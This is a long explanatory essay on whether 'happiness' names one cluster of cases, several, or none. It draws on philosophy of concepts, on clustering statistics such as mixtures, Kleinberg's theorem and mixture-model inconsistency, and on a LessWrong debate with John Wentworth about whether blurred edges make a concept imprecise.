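# When a word like "happiness" names several loosely related clusters instead of one concept

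## What it means for a word to name a cluster

Words such as "bird", "chair" and "happiness" each cover many things that differ from one another. Sometimes those things are alike enough to form a single cluster, so we can describe a typical member and how far others differ from it, even if nobody can say exactly where the cluster ends. Sometimes one word covers several clusters that have little to do with each other, or a range of cases in which no clusters stand out. It is hard to tell which of these is true of "happiness". Researchers who want to measure happiness need to know, and so does anyone who wants to teach the concept by examples.

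*International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, ranks Finland first in the world and Indonesia 87th. Yet in Gallup's *What Is the World's Emotional Temperature?*, which draws on interviews from 2024, Indonesia comes first for the share of people who smiled or laughed a lot the day before. Both rankings can be right, because the first is based on how people judge their lives as a whole and the second on how they felt or behaved yesterday. The two lists aren't simply opposites, since Denmark is near the top of the first and also leads Gallup's list for enjoyment. To say whether Finns or Indonesians are happier, we have to decide whether the two surveys measure the same thing.

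Life evaluation, also called life satisfaction, is a person's overall judgement of their life, often given as a number from 0 to 10. Affect is how pleasant or unpleasant a person's feelings are over a given period. Well-being is how well a life goes for the person living it. It is a value term, and it may or may not coincide with feeling happy. Survey researchers, including Helliwell and colleagues, use "subjective wellbeing" for life evaluations and emotions taken together, which blurs this distinction a little. The term labels a set of measurements and leaves open whether people who score well on them have lives that go well.

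### Things as points in a space

When we talk about "groups" of similar things, we rely on a geometrical picture. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and artificial intelligence, gives a popular version of it in *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*. A robin has a mass, a volume, a colour, a top flying speed and so on. If each property is a dimension, the robin is a point in an imagined space, which Yudkowsky calls thingspace and others usually call feature space. Heavier robins tend to be bulkier, so on a plot of mass against volume they fall nearly along a line, a pattern that is hard to notice by looking at robins one at a time.

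A cluster is a group of points in feature space that lie closer to one another than to the points around them. Yudkowsky asks the reader to map every bird in the world so that, as far as possible, the more similar people find two birds, the closer together they lie. Robins, sparrows, canaries and pigeons each form a tight cluster, and these clusters are packed together in a dense middle. Eagles and falcons lie a short way off, and chickens, ostriches and penguins lie further out. Together, the birds form one larger cluster with a few outliers.

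The picture also separates the things a word covers (its extension) from the features by which people recognise them (its intension). Yudkowsky imagines the intension of "bird" as a glow over the space, bright over the robins, dim over the penguins and absent over Abraham Lincoln. He holds that birds were already clustered in the world before people observed the cluster and formed a category that roughly matches it. A definition only needs to lead a listener to the right region, which "feathered flying things" does even though it is false of penguins.

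Before we can ask whether happy things cluster together, we have to decide what kind of thing can be happy. With birds the choice is clear, because each point is one animal. With happiness, a point might be a moment of someone's experience, a person over a year, or a whole life. Affect is a property of stretches of time, while life evaluation is a judgement about a whole life.

Choosing the dimensions is a further difficulty, which Yudkowsky partly concedes. In a sequel, *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008), he admits that a space with a dimension for every attribute, including overlapping ones such as mass, volume and density, may be too poorly defined to have a size. He also grants that one cannot tell where observations are dense without first dividing up the space a little. Peter Gärdenfors's "conceptual spaces", used in philosophy and cognitive science, resemble thingspace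 but are stricter. In them, closeness represents similarity, and a theorist picks the dimensions for each domain. His standard example is colour, whose dimensions are hue, saturation and brightness. Researchers can reconstruct that space from people's judgements of which colours look alike. Gärdenfors himself raised the worry that a theorist could choose a space in which their favourite properties count as natural.

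Scholz and Vosgerau (2025) argue in *Conceptual spaces* that the framework describes how a mind saves effort, without assuring us that the resulting concepts match anything in the world. It offers no way to distinguish even real kinds from fictional ones. They suggest that natural concepts are the ones people discover by interacting with the world. This warning seems right, though it does not make feature space useless. It means that a claim to have found a cluster is always relative to a list of features, and that the cluster has to support predictions about features one has not yet checked. An animal with feathers, for example, will very probably lay eggs. Yudkowsky's invented word "wiggin", for a person with black hair and green eyes, has an exact definition, but learning that somebody is a wiggin gives no reason to expect anything else about them.

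The idea that things can form a group without sharing a defining feature is much older than thingspace. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein looked for something common to everything people call a game and found only a "network of similarities overlapping and criss-crossing". He called these similarities family resemblances, because relatives share build, features, eye colour, gait and temperament in different combinations. McGinn complains in *Family Resemblance* that Wittgenstein introduced the idea casually and explained it very little. *Philosophical Investigations 65ff* notes that commentators still disagree about what his remarks mean.

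*Family resemblances and criteria*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, disputes many readers' view that Wittgenstein thought games form a family because they resemble one another. It argues that this reading gets the relation backwards, since the Churchills do not become Churchills by looking alike. Things can also come to share a name through connections other than resemblance. A "happy event" need not resemble a happy person in any respect, and is probably called happy because of its effect on people. If enough uses of a word spread in this way, a map of their similarities will not show what connects them.

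### Four arrangements

Family resemblance alone doesn't determine the shape of a group. Overlapping similarities can form a compact cluster, in which nearly everything is close to nearly everything else, or a long, straggling chain, so it helps to describe the possible shapes separately.

The most familiar case is a single cluster with a blurred edge. Kitchen chairs, office chairs and armchairs share most of the features that matter in a chair, so they sit near the centre. Barstools and beanbags are near the edge, where people are unsure whether to call something a chair. The centre and spread of the cluster can be estimated from examples, and misclassifying a beanbag hardly changes either estimate. Something can be far from the centre without being a borderline case. A penguin is an untypical bird, but nobody doubts that it is one.

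Some clusters have more internal structure than this. Yudkowsky's example is "mother", which psychologists describe as a radial category. The central case is a woman who conceives a child, gives birth to it and raises it. The egg donor, the surrogate and the adoptive mother each share one part of that role. They have little in common with each other, but the same word covers them all because each resembles the central case.

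"Bat" names two separate clusters, flying mammals and wooden clubs, with nothing between them. If a learner averaged over a large collection of both, the average would fall in the gap and describe no bat. A larger collection would only make that average more precise.

If Wittgenstein was right, games form a chain of overlapping groups with no common core. Chess and tennis both have winners and losers. Tennis and throwing a ball against a wall both require a ball and a good eye, but a child throwing the ball has no opponent. Throwing the ball and dancing ring-a-ring-a-roses are both amusements without a contest. Each game resembles its neighbours in the chain, but chess and ring-a-ring-a-roses have very little in common. Wittgenstein compared this to a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap, not because one fibre runs its whole length. The activities in the middle of the chain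 are no more clearly games than those at the ends, which makes "game" different from "mother". Wittgenstein gave examples but didn't measure how similar games are, so they may cluster more than he thought.

Lastly, a word may cover part of a continuous range with no clusters in it. Bathwater can be any temperature from cold to hot, and no natural break marks where "warm" begins. Because the temperatures don't cluster, the average for a hundred warm baths will depend on which baths were sampled and where people set the limits of "warm".

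Gärdenfors's framework includes an exact condition, convexity, that distinguishes some of these cases. A region of the space is convex if, for any two points inside it, every point between them is also inside. "Bat" fails because the points between the animal and the club are not bats. A chain that bends back on itself can also fail, since points between its ends may lie outside it. "Warm" passes because any temperature between two warm temperatures is warm, yet its region contains no cluster. The condition can therefore be used to detect a word that spans a gap, but meeting it doesn't show that a word names a real group.

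Happiness could take any of the four shapes. Cheerfulness, contentment and satisfaction with one's life may go together closely enough to form one cluster, or they may form two, one of feelings and one of judgements. They may form a chain, with contentment in the middle because it has something in common with both a cheerful mood and a favourable judgement of one's life. Or people may differ only by degrees in every respect, without forming clusters. The contrast between Finland and Indonesia doesn't show which of these is right. It shows that life evaluation and affect are distinct dimensions, as mass and volume are for robins, but points that vary along two dimensions may still form a single cluster.

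### Vagueness and ambiguity

People use "vague" for two different problems, vagueness and ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* defines a term as vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. The ancient puzzle of the heap depends on such cases. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, yet repeating that step often enough would leave a single grain that still counts as a heap. A word is ambiguous when it has more than one sense, so whether it applies depends on which sense the speaker means.

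Paul Égré's entry on vagueness (2026) in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains how a vague word can still carry information. "Tall" means roughly "of a height greater than t", where t is a threshold that the language leaves open. Learning that Safia is taller than 173 cm rules out every height below that, while learning only that she is tall rules out none for certain but gives reason to expect a greater height than before. It is disputed whether such a blurred edge is a defect in a concept.

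More facts about a case do not resolve vagueness. One can know that a man is exactly 180 cm tall and still not know whether to call him tall. Ambiguity, however, can often be resolved by asking the speaker a single question. Asking "Did you mean their lives or their moods?" removes much of the puzzle about Finland and Indonesia, which suggests that the puzzle involves ambiguity. The same question does not help someone who rates their life at 6 out of 10 and wonders whether that counts as happy. A word can be both ambiguous and vague, with several senses that each have unclear boundaries.

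A general word can apply to different kinds of things while having only one sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on ambiguity gives the example of "uncle", which covers both a mother's brother and a father's brother but is not ambiguous between them. The word simply leaves the side of the family unspecified. Likewise, finding two kinds of happy people does not by itself show that "happy" has two senses.

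The line between vagueness and ambiguity is less sharp than these examples suggest. As Égré observes, a vague word also has many possible precise readings. The difference is in how far apart the readings are. "Taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm" are next to each other, whereas the two meanings of "bat", the animal and the baseball bat, are far apart. Helliwell and colleagues distinguish happiness as an emotion from happiness as a judgement, as when people are happy about the weather or with their lives, and they think daily life affects the judgement partly through the emotion. Senses linked in this way seem further apart than two thresholds for "tall" but much closer than the two meanings of "bat". Linguists usually reserve the term "polysemous", which Liu (2025) examines in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, for words with several related senses.

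Words such as "intelligent" leave open which qualities count and how much weight each should have, and Égré treats this as vagueness in several dimensions. "Happy" could also be vague in this way instead of ambiguous, with one sense that combines feelings and judgements about life in unsettled proportions. If so, a person who hears about a cheerful man with a low opinion of his own life should balance the two facts and arrive at one hesitant answer about whether he is happy. If the word is ambiguous, the same person should feel able to answer yes in one sense and no in the other.

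### Variety among things and variety among speakers

So far the question has mostly been whether the things people call happy fall into one group. Whether people apply one criterion when they use the word is a separate question. Either question can have a clear answer when the other does not, but writers on the subject easily confuse them.

Suppose one person recognises birds by their feathers and another by their beaks. They will agree about almost every animal they meet, because feathers and beaks go together, so the difference in their criteria will rarely show. Everyone who learned the definition of "wiggin" would apply the same criterion, but the things it picks out would still not form a cluster. The things called "bat" fall into two groups, but competent speakers of English know both senses, so they have nothing to disagree about. A sixteen-year-old and a fifty-year-old may well set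 the threshold for "old" at different ages, and there is no gap in the range of human ages that would lead them to agree.

Differences in criteria do the most harm when people have some of the features but not others. If everyone with pleasant feelings also judged their life a success, it would hardly matter that one speaker used "happy" for the feelings and another for the judgment. When some people have pleasant feelings but don't judge their life a success, the two speakers will disagree about whether those people are happy, and each may think the other has the facts wrong.

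Different patterns of word use can also produce the same totals when answers are pooled. If half of a group calls the cheerful man happy and half does not, the group may contain two camps, each with its own firm criterion. Every member may instead know both senses and have picked one more or less by chance, or they may all share a single sense and he is a borderline case of it. To separate these possibilities, researchers have to put several cases to the same person, preferably more than once. They would still have to measure happy people themselves to find out whether those people form one group or several.

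Some surveys let respondents decide what counts as being happy. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes to Happiness* (2026) asked people in 29 countries whether they were happy, and Indonesia and the Netherlands ranked highest. Counting the yes answers doesn't show whether an Indonesian and a Dutch respondent used the same criterion, or whether one was thinking of having laughed yesterday and the other of having a life in good order.

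## How statistics tells one cluster from several or none

Suppose we measure one property of 10,000 birds and the results follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 3.55 and a variance of 2.08. (The figures come from an online argument over whether a concept with blurred edges can be precise.) The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 1.44. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the sample size gives the standard error, which measures how far the sample's average is likely to be from the true mean. Here it is 1.44 divided by 100, or about 0.014, so we know the centre of this cluster to within a few hundredths.

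A bird that scores 6.43 is two standard deviations above the mean. About 5% of the cluster's members lie at least that far from the centre, so the bird could still belong to it. Whether we should count it as a member depends on whether there are other clusters nearby. If a second cluster of the same size and spread has its centre at 9.32, the bird lies halfway between the two and has an even chance of belonging to either. Measuring a million more birds would improve our estimates of both centres, but the chance would stay at one half.

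### Precise averages without a cluster

A precise mean and variance do not imply a real cluster, because the rule for the standard error works for any distribution with a finite variance. One example is a mixture, which is a distribution made by combining several simpler ones, called its components. Suppose half the points come from a normal distribution centred at 0 and half from one centred at 10, each with a variance of 1. The overall mean is 5. The overall variance is 26, which is the sum of the variance within each component (1) and the squared distance from each centre to the overall mean (5² = 25).

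With 10,000 observations, the standard error is about 0.05 for the mean and 0.10 for the variance. A single normal distribution with a variance of 26 would give a standard error of about 0.37 for the variance, so the estimate is more precise for the two groups than it would be for one real cluster. But as with the two kinds of bat, the average falls in a gap, with almost no points near 5. About 3 points in 100,000 fall between 4 and 6, so most samples of 10,000 would have none there. The single normal distribution would put about 1,550 of the 10,000 in that interval.

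A distribution can also have an obvious centre but no mean. For example, a lamp one metre from an endless straight wall swings to random angles and flashes, and we mark where each flash hits the wall. Most marks lie close to the point opposite the lamp, and they thin out evenly on both sides. But occasionally the lamp points almost parallel to the wall and the mark lands kilometres away. The marks follow a Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so large that the average is as erratic as a single mark, however many marks we collect. The median of 10,000 marks, however, has a standard error of about 1.6 centimetres. So an estimable mean is neither necessary nor sufficient for a cluster to exist.

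### Humps and components

Plotting the data and counting the humps is better than relying on the mean, but the number of humps need not match the number of components. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002), in *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, examined a favourite classroom example of a two-humped distribution, the heights of men and women taken together. In a national survey of Americans in their twenties, the mean height was 69.3 inches for men and 64.1 for women, with standard deviations a little under 3 inches. When they combined two normal curves with these values, they got one broad hump.

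In the simplest case, two normal components are equally common and have the same standard deviation. Their mixture then has two humps only when their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, an exact rule that dates back to 1904. A bell curve bends downwards, like the top of a hill, within one standard deviation of its centre, and bends upwards further out. If the centres are less than two standard deviations apart, both curves bend downwards at the midpoint between them, so their sum has a peak there. If the centres are further apart, both curves bend upwards at the midpoint, so their sum has a dip there.

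Unequal groups usually have to be further apart. If their spreads are equal, they need to be about 2.4 standard deviations apart with a 60:40 split and about 2.7 with a 70:30 split. Schilling and colleagues estimate that most mixed classes of students would need a gap of at least 6.1 inches between the average man and the average woman. The actual gap in the survey was 5.2 inches.

Many pictures of student heights show two humps, and part of the reason seems to be that people misreport their heights. When 77 men in a Californian class wrote down their heights, far too many gave their height as exactly six feet, presumably because men an inch or two shorter had rounded up. Chance also plays a part. A photograph from 1914 shows 175 students at a Connecticut college lined up by height, and the line has two humps even though the students were all men and were measured in their stockinged feet.

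Both mistakes are easy to make with happiness. Suppose people rate their lives from 0 to 10, and there are two equally common kinds of people, each with a standard deviation of 2 in their ratings. Their averages would have to differ by more than 4 points before a second hump appeared, so a survey with one smooth hump could still contain two kinds of people. Two humps could also appear in a survey of only one kind of people if respondents have favourite numbers, as the Californian students did.

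More measurements can help separate clusters. Two groups whose centres are 1.5 standard deviations apart on one measure will show a single hump. On four such measures that are unrelated to one another within each group, the centres are 3 standard deviations apart, and a plot along the line joining them will show two humps. Measures that largely repeat one another add much less. Asking about several different things is therefore a better way to find kinds of happy people than asking the same question in several ways.

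### Methods that always find clusters

Many clustering methods divide data into clusters even when the data contain none. In k-means, one of the most widely used, the analyst chooses a number k, and a program places k centres to minimise the sum of the squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. If the points are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and k is 2, the centres end up at 2.5 and 7.5 and the boundary at 5, although the points are no sparser there than elsewhere. The split still looks like a success because the average squared distance to the nearest centre is 75% lower than with a single centre.

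We can judge that figure against evenly spread points, which make a good baseline because they have no clusters. When k-means splits them in two, the same quantity still falls by 75%. It falls by only 64% for a single normal cluster, but by about 96% for the mixture centred at 0 and 10. Holt (1953), in *Cluster Analysis*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already proposed an even spread as the background against which clusters stand out and need explaining.

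The gap statistic turns this comparison into a test. For each value of k, the analyst calculates how tightly the data cluster around their centres and compares this with the result for evenly scattered points. The chosen k is roughly the one beyond which the data's advantage over the scattered points stops growing. The answer depends on the region over which the points are scattered. If a single long, thin cluster runs diagonally across a plot, splitting it in half reduces the squared distances by about 64%, whereas splitting points scattered evenly over a square reduces them by only 37.5%. With the square as the baseline, the analyst can therefore mistake one elongated cluster for two. Stretching the baseline in the same direction as the data corrects this.

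The dip test is a formal test for more than one hump. It measures how far the data depart from the closest distribution with a single hump, then estimates how often chance alone would produce so large a departure. Because it detects only humps, it would miss the two sexes in the survey of heights. It also cannot distinguish one cluster from none, because an even range of bathwater temperatures and a tight cluster of them would both count as having no more than one hump.

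Information criteria are designed to find components, including overlapping ones. The analyst fits a mixture with one component, then two, then three, and scores each by how probable it makes the data, minus a penalty for every number estimated. In one dimension, each additional normal component adds three numbers (a centre, a spread and a share of the population). Under the common Bayesian information criterion, a second component is worth adding to a model of 10,000 observations if it raises the logarithm of the data's probability by more than about 13.8. With 100 observations, the threshold is about 6.9.

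A problem arises when the real distribution has one hump that is not exactly normal, because a second component will then improve the fit slightly by taking up some of the difference in shape. Suppose it adds 0.005 per observation to the log-likelihood. With 100 observations, the gain is 0.5 and the analyst keeps one component. With 10,000 observations from the same population, the gain is 50 and the analyst reports two.

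Another common measure, the silhouette score, compares each point's average distance to the rest of its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and a high score means that the groups are compact and well separated. *Tutorial* (2023), a guide to planning studies that look for subgroups, treats a score of 0.5 or more as grounds for rejecting the hypothesis that all the observations belong to one group. This cut-off is not reliable for every kind of data. For points spread evenly along a single line and split at the middle, the average silhouette is about 0.63, so an analyst who applied the cut-off would wrongly conclude that the data contain two groups.

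In simulations, a larger sample helps little when groups overlap. *Statistical power for cluster analysis* (2020) tested how often k-means detected groups built into artificial data with two features. With two groups of equal size whose centres were 4 units apart, it detected clustering 82% of the time from a sample of 10. When one group made up 90% of the population and the centres were 5 units apart, the rate was 71% for a sample of 10 and 92% for a sample of 20. Across the simulations, detection depended mainly on the distance between the groups and much less on the number of observations. By contrast, a larger sample always makes the estimate of a mean more precise, as long as the variance is finite. A survey of a million people could therefore estimate average happiness very precisely and still fail to show whether there are two kinds of happy people.

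### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

As early as 1953, Holt doubted that a better method would avoid these faults. We want points in the same cluster to be close together and points in different clusters to be far apart, but dividing the data into more groups shrinks both kinds of distance. He thought there was no answer to how much separation between clusters we should give up for closeness within them.

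Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, gave the difficulty a precise form. He considered any rule that takes the distances between a set of points and divides the points into groups, and he laid down three conditions for it:

- **Scale invariance.** Multiplying all the distances by the same number, as when we change from inches to centimetres, leaves the groups unchanged.
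- **Richness.** Every possible division of the points is the answer for some set of distances.
- **Consistency.** If we shrink distances within the groups and stretch distances between them, the groups stay the same.

No rule meets all three conditions, though each seems modest. The conflict is easy to see with only two points. There is one distance between them, and changing it only rescales the data, so scale invariance requires the same answer at every distance. The rule must always join the two points or always separate them, which violates richness.

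For larger sets, the proof also needs consistency. With four people who form two pairs, richness means that some set of distances makes the rule return the two pairs, and another makes it put all four people in one group. Consistency then requires the rule to return one group whenever all the distances are small enough, and the two pairs whenever the distances within pairs are small enough and those between pairs are large enough. If the distances between pairs are small and those within pairs are far smaller still, the rule returns one group. Multiplying every distance by the same large number can make the distances between pairs large while those within pairs remain small. The rule must now return the two pairs, but scale invariance forbids the result from changing.

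Kleinberg also showed that any two of the conditions can hold together. His examples all use single linkage, a method that starts with every point on its own and keeps joining the closest groups. The analyst has to choose when to stop, because the distances alone do not settle it. If the analyst stops at a chosen number of groups, richness fails. If the analyst joins only points within a fixed distance of each other, scale invariance fails, because that distance has to be in some unit. If the limit is a fixed fraction of the largest distance in the data, consistency fails.

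Consistency is the easiest of the conditions to doubt. Suppose ten people form one cluster, and we shrink the distances within each half of it almost to nothing while leaving the distances between the halves alone. Consistency requires that they remain one cluster, because no distance within it has grown, but most people would now see two. Kleinberg proved that k-means violates consistency, which is hard to count as a flaw given this example. He also found that some weaker versions of the conditions are compatible. The theorem therefore rules out a method that needs no decision from its user, at least if we want all three conditions in full. It does not show that clusters are unreal or that clustering is hopeless.

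### When more data bring more groups

An estimate is consistent, in a sense unrelated to Kleinberg's, if it settles on the true value as the sample grows without limit. Several popular methods for estimating the number of components in a mixture are not consistent in this sense.

A Dirichlet process mixture is a model with infinitely many components, only some of which have produced any of the data so far. Analysts like it because they do not have to choose the number of groups in advance. They start with a probability for each way of grouping the data, update these probabilities using the observations, and then work out the probable number of groups. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, applied it to a very simple case. All the data came from one normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the model used normal components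 with the same variance. As the amount of data grew, the model's probability for a single group, the correct answer, went to zero.

The proof compares the correct answer, one group, with rivals that put a single point in a group of its own. Each rival is improbable, and becomes more so as the sample grows. But n points give n such rivals, and together they remain at least about 35% as probable as the correct answer, however large n becomes. That alone keeps the probability of one group from settling above about 74%. Other rivals split off two points, three points and so on. Adding them gives a sum that grows without limit, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, so the rivals together eventually become far more probable than the correct answer.

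Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, extended the result to a wider family of models and to many shapes of component. The inconsistency matters less for other uses of these models. A Dirichlet process mixture can still describe the overall shape of the data correctly, because the extra components may be vanishingly small. It is unclear how much harm the inconsistency does in ordinary samples. As *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) points out, nobody knows how fast the probabilities go wrong, and with limited data other settings of the model may matter more. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) discusses repairs, such as merging and discarding small groups afterwards.

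Miller and Harrison recommended a different model, which assumes a finite but unknown number of components and assigns a probability to each possible number. As data accumulate, this finite mixture model settles on the right number if the components have exactly the shape the analyst assumes. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, proved that if the assumed shape is even slightly wrong, the probability of every finite number of components goes to zero. The proof holds under mild conditions, which the usual normal components satisfy. However many groups the analyst has found, enough further data will shift the probability to larger numbers. This happens for the same reason that the information criterion gave the wrong answer, which is that approximating a non-normal shape ever more closely takes ever more normal curves.

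Cai and colleagues illustrated this with samples of 50 to 10,000 points. When the data came from one or two normal components, the model found the right number. When the components had a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, the number it found kept rising as the sample grew. The same happened with a mixture of two normal components when just 1% of the points came from a different distribution. It also happened with real data on gene activity in about 3,000 mouse brain cells. The model found the accepted number of cell types when they gave it 100 cells, but exceeded that number as they added the rest. Setting an upper limit on the number of groups doesn't solve this, because the model then typically finds as many groups as the limit allows.

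These results describe what happens as samples grow without end, and Cai and colleagues accept that a count from a particular sample may still be useful. Their experiments suggest checking the count by repeating the analysis on larger and larger portions of the data. The number of groups may reflect something in the population if it levels off, but if it keeps climbing, it depends on how much data the researcher collected. Happiness data need this check because answers on a scale from 0 to 10 cannot follow a bell curve exactly. A continuous range with no clusters is especially likely to mislead, because no finite number of bell curves adds up to a flat line.

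### What counts as a true cluster

Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, argues that the correct number of clusters depends on what the clusters are for, whereas we have so far assumed that there is only one correct number. He describes a mixture of five normal components in two dimensions that has four humps, because two of the components share a centre. Two of the humps have only a shallow valley between them, so if we look for separate dense regions, we can find three. Asking k-means for five clusters produces a division that matches none of these. All four answers describe the same distribution, so even someone who knew it perfectly would have to choose among them.

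The choice depends on which properties of a cluster matter for the task. Representing each group of images in a database by a single picture requires groups whose members are all close to a central example. A biologist sorting animals into species may want groups that are connected but very spread out. These aims can conflict, as in Hennig's example of a ball of points surrounded by a wide ring. The ring is connected and clearly separate from the ball, but points on opposite sides of it are further apart than any others in the data. Whether the ring is a cluster depends on whether we care about connection or closeness. Wittgenstein's chain of games raises the same difficulty.

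Choosing the features matters just as much. A researcher could group students by their marks in the sciences, the humanities or all subjects together, and no automatic procedure can decide which grouping should interest the researcher. A real distinction may also not show up in the chosen features. Men and women, for example, are different groups but may answer a survey of attitudes in much the same way.

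Some groupings are still better than others. Hennig holds that researchers have to say what they mean by a cluster and then accept that the data may not contain any. Van Mechelen, Hennig and Kiers (2023), in *Onset of an outline map to get a hold on the jungle*, distinguish finding groups from constructing them. A company that sorts its customers into five segments for five advertising campaigns is constructing groups, which need only be useful. Claiming to have found groups means claiming that their members have something in common beyond the data used to sort them. Van Mechelen and colleagues think that such a claim needs support from knowledge of the subject, because a clustering method will impose groups on the data whether or not the claim is true.

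Hennig's argument seems strongest where groups overlap. For the mixture centred at 0 and 10, the choice of definition hardly matters, because there are two components, two humps and two dense regions, and k-means with k set to 2 divides the points in the same place. Even here, data cannot prove that there are only two humps. Hennig notes that for any distribution there are others with more humps that are too similar for any amount of data to tell apart, though nobody has a reason to believe in those extra humps. The definitions give different answers when groups overlap as much as the heights of men and women do, and groups of happy people, if there are any, may well overlap that much.

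When we ask whether "happiness" names a cluster, the aim is to find any clusters that exist. A good test is whether a grouping supports new predictions, which "wiggin" did not. A researcher could sort people by their moods and life evaluations, then check whether the groups also differ in, say, their sleep or friendships by more than the original scores would predict.

### Groups of people and groups of questions

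Many studies of happiness use factor analysis, which is easily confused with cluster analysis. In a table with a row for each person and a column for each question, cluster analysis groups the rows and factor analysis groups the columns. Factor analysis finds questions whose answers rise and fall together and explains the pattern with a smaller number of underlying dimensions, called factors. Robins' mass and volume would give a single factor, size, but this would not show whether robins come in two sizes or a continuous range.

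Two scores can be strongly correlated across a population even if they are unrelated within each group that makes it up. Suppose each person has one score for mood and one for life evaluation. Half the people belong to a group centred at 0 on both scores, and half to a group centred at 10 on both. Within each group, both scores have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. Across everyone, their correlation is 25/26, or about 0.96 out of a maximum of 1. A factor analysis would show one strong dimension of happiness, even though, once we knew someone's group, knowing their mood would not help us predict how they judge their life.

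Adding two more groups of the same size, one with a mood of 0 and a life evaluation of 10 and the other the reverse, drops the correlation to zero. The two questions no longer share a factor, but the people form four distinct clusters. A population with no clusters, in which both scores vary smoothly and independently, would also have a correlation of zero. Since factor analysis usually starts from the correlations alone, it cannot distinguish these two populations.

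When a factor analysis of a happiness survey separates feelings from judgements about life, it gives evidence of two dimensions but doesn't show whether there are two kinds of happy people. To find out, a researcher has to look at how people are spread across both dimensions. If the groups were as far apart as those in the example, a plot would clearly show two clusters. If they overlapped as much as the heights of men and women do, the plot might show only one.

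## The argument that blurred edges do not make a concept imprecise

The example of a cluster with a mean of 3.55 and a variance of 2.08 comes from an argument about trees in the comments on *Classification of AI alignment research*, a post about how to make AI systems pursue what people want, published on the online forum LessWrong. The post claimed that people would have to align a vastly superhuman system perfectly. One commenter replied that "good enough" is all anyone ever gets. John Wentworth, a researcher who works on the mathematics of abstraction, disagreed. He thought that "human values" refers to something definite, much as "flower" does, so a system aims either at that thing or at something else.

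A critic objected that people can have a word that names nothing. Wentworth accepted that this can happen but thought that most words do name something. He expected that people who had long been isolated and had developed their own language among trees would have a word for trees that matched ours. He also described a check in which two people in separate, identical rooms are each asked to point to whatever a word names. If they keep pointing to the same thing, the word probably names a real pattern. He admitted that human values are too abstract for this exact check.

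He also relied on how quickly children learn words. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, he used the example of a baby learning "apple". There are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible million-bit pictures, and a rule for spotting apples has to give a yes or no for each. A learner with no idea which rules were likely would need about that many labelled pictures. Babies need one or two, so they must already sort things in roughly the way the word does. This is a good argument that people share expectations about what words mean. It is weaker evidence that those expectations match the world, because people might agree just because they have similar brains.

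The critic then asked whether an acorn is a tree, and asked the same about a seedling, a sprouted acorn in a plastic bag, a dead tree lying on the ground, a log, and a log without its bark. Some culture probably disagrees with ours about at least two of these, and one person might give different answers in different contexts. The critic didn't doubt that trees exist, or that a good clustering method would find a group roughly like the things we call trees. But a machine looking for the one true definition of "tree" would soon have trouble finding it.

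Wentworth called these the wrong questions. We can know a cluster's mean and variance accurately while being unsure whether a particular point belongs to it, and in his view that accuracy is what makes the concept precise. "Tree" refers to a generative model, a description of how a kind of thing varies that is detailed enough to produce realistic made-up examples. The model might cover how tall trees grow, how they branch and how they change with age, and it could be exact without settling whether a log is a tree. He said the same of one person's values. What she wants should sometimes have no clear answer, because her values themselves don't settle every question.

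This is right as a point about statistics. But the mixture centred at 0 and 10 also has a precise mean and variance, even though it isn't one cluster. Wentworth limits the claim to cases where the process by which people attach labels is "working correctly" and has found a real pattern. So if there is a cluster, its blurred edges don't make the concept imprecise, but we don't know whether there is one for "happiness".

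### What logs can teach us about saplings

Suppose someone would call a log a tree in one conversation and refuse to in another. Wentworth assumed that both responses express a single concept, to which logs half belong. The critic saw that they could just as well express two related concepts that share a word. An AI system could likewise treat "tree" as having several definitions and pick one by context.

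Wentworth answered that a system with separate concepts for saplings and logs would make worse predictions, because it wouldn't apply what it learned about logs to saplings. Someone who saws through a log and finds growth rings should expect a sapling to be forming them too. If the system does apply such facts to both, it isn't really treating the word as having separate meanings. Wentworth added that he didn't think the matter was quite that simple.

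His answer can serve as a test. Two kinds of thing that a word covers pass if studying either one improves your predictions about the other. "Bat" fails because you learn nothing about the club by dissecting the animal. The test needs a baseline, though. After studying one wiggin (a person with black hair and green eyes), you will know where to find the next one's liver, but only because both are people. In the same way, studying logs has to improve our predictions about saplings more than it improves our predictions about rhubarb.

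Whether one concept or two predicts better also depends on how much data the learner has. Suppose a forester wants to know the average density of the wood in logs and in saplings, and has measured 20 of each. Pooling all 40 measurements gives a steadier average, but one that is slightly wrong for both kinds if their true averages differ. The pooled average still has the smaller expected squared error if the true averages are less than about 0.32 standard deviations apart. With 2,000 of each, that limit drops to about 0.03. As with mixtures, more data favors more groups, so the forester may do better with one concept at first and with two after measuring more of the same kinds of wood.

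A sensible learner would keep a general concept with two narrower ones under it, and use each kind to learn some things about the other. Wentworth's wording allows this, since he says that we can learn about trees from a log "to the extent that" the log is a tree. But then the choice between one concept and two becomes a matter of degree. Related senses of a word share some facts but not others, so they fall somewhere between one concept and two.

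To apply the test to happiness, we would need people who have one of its features without the other. Some people feel cheerful on most days but have a low opinion of their lives, while others are satisfied with their lives but don't feel cheerful on most days. People with both features are of little use, because whatever we learn from them could be due to either. A researcher would record facts about the cheerful group that weren't used to select it, such as what raises their happiness, how long the rise lasts and how they treat other people. The researcher would then check whether those facts hold for the satisfied group, and vice versa. The facts would have to hold better than they do for people with neither feature, or the researcher has only learned something about people in general.

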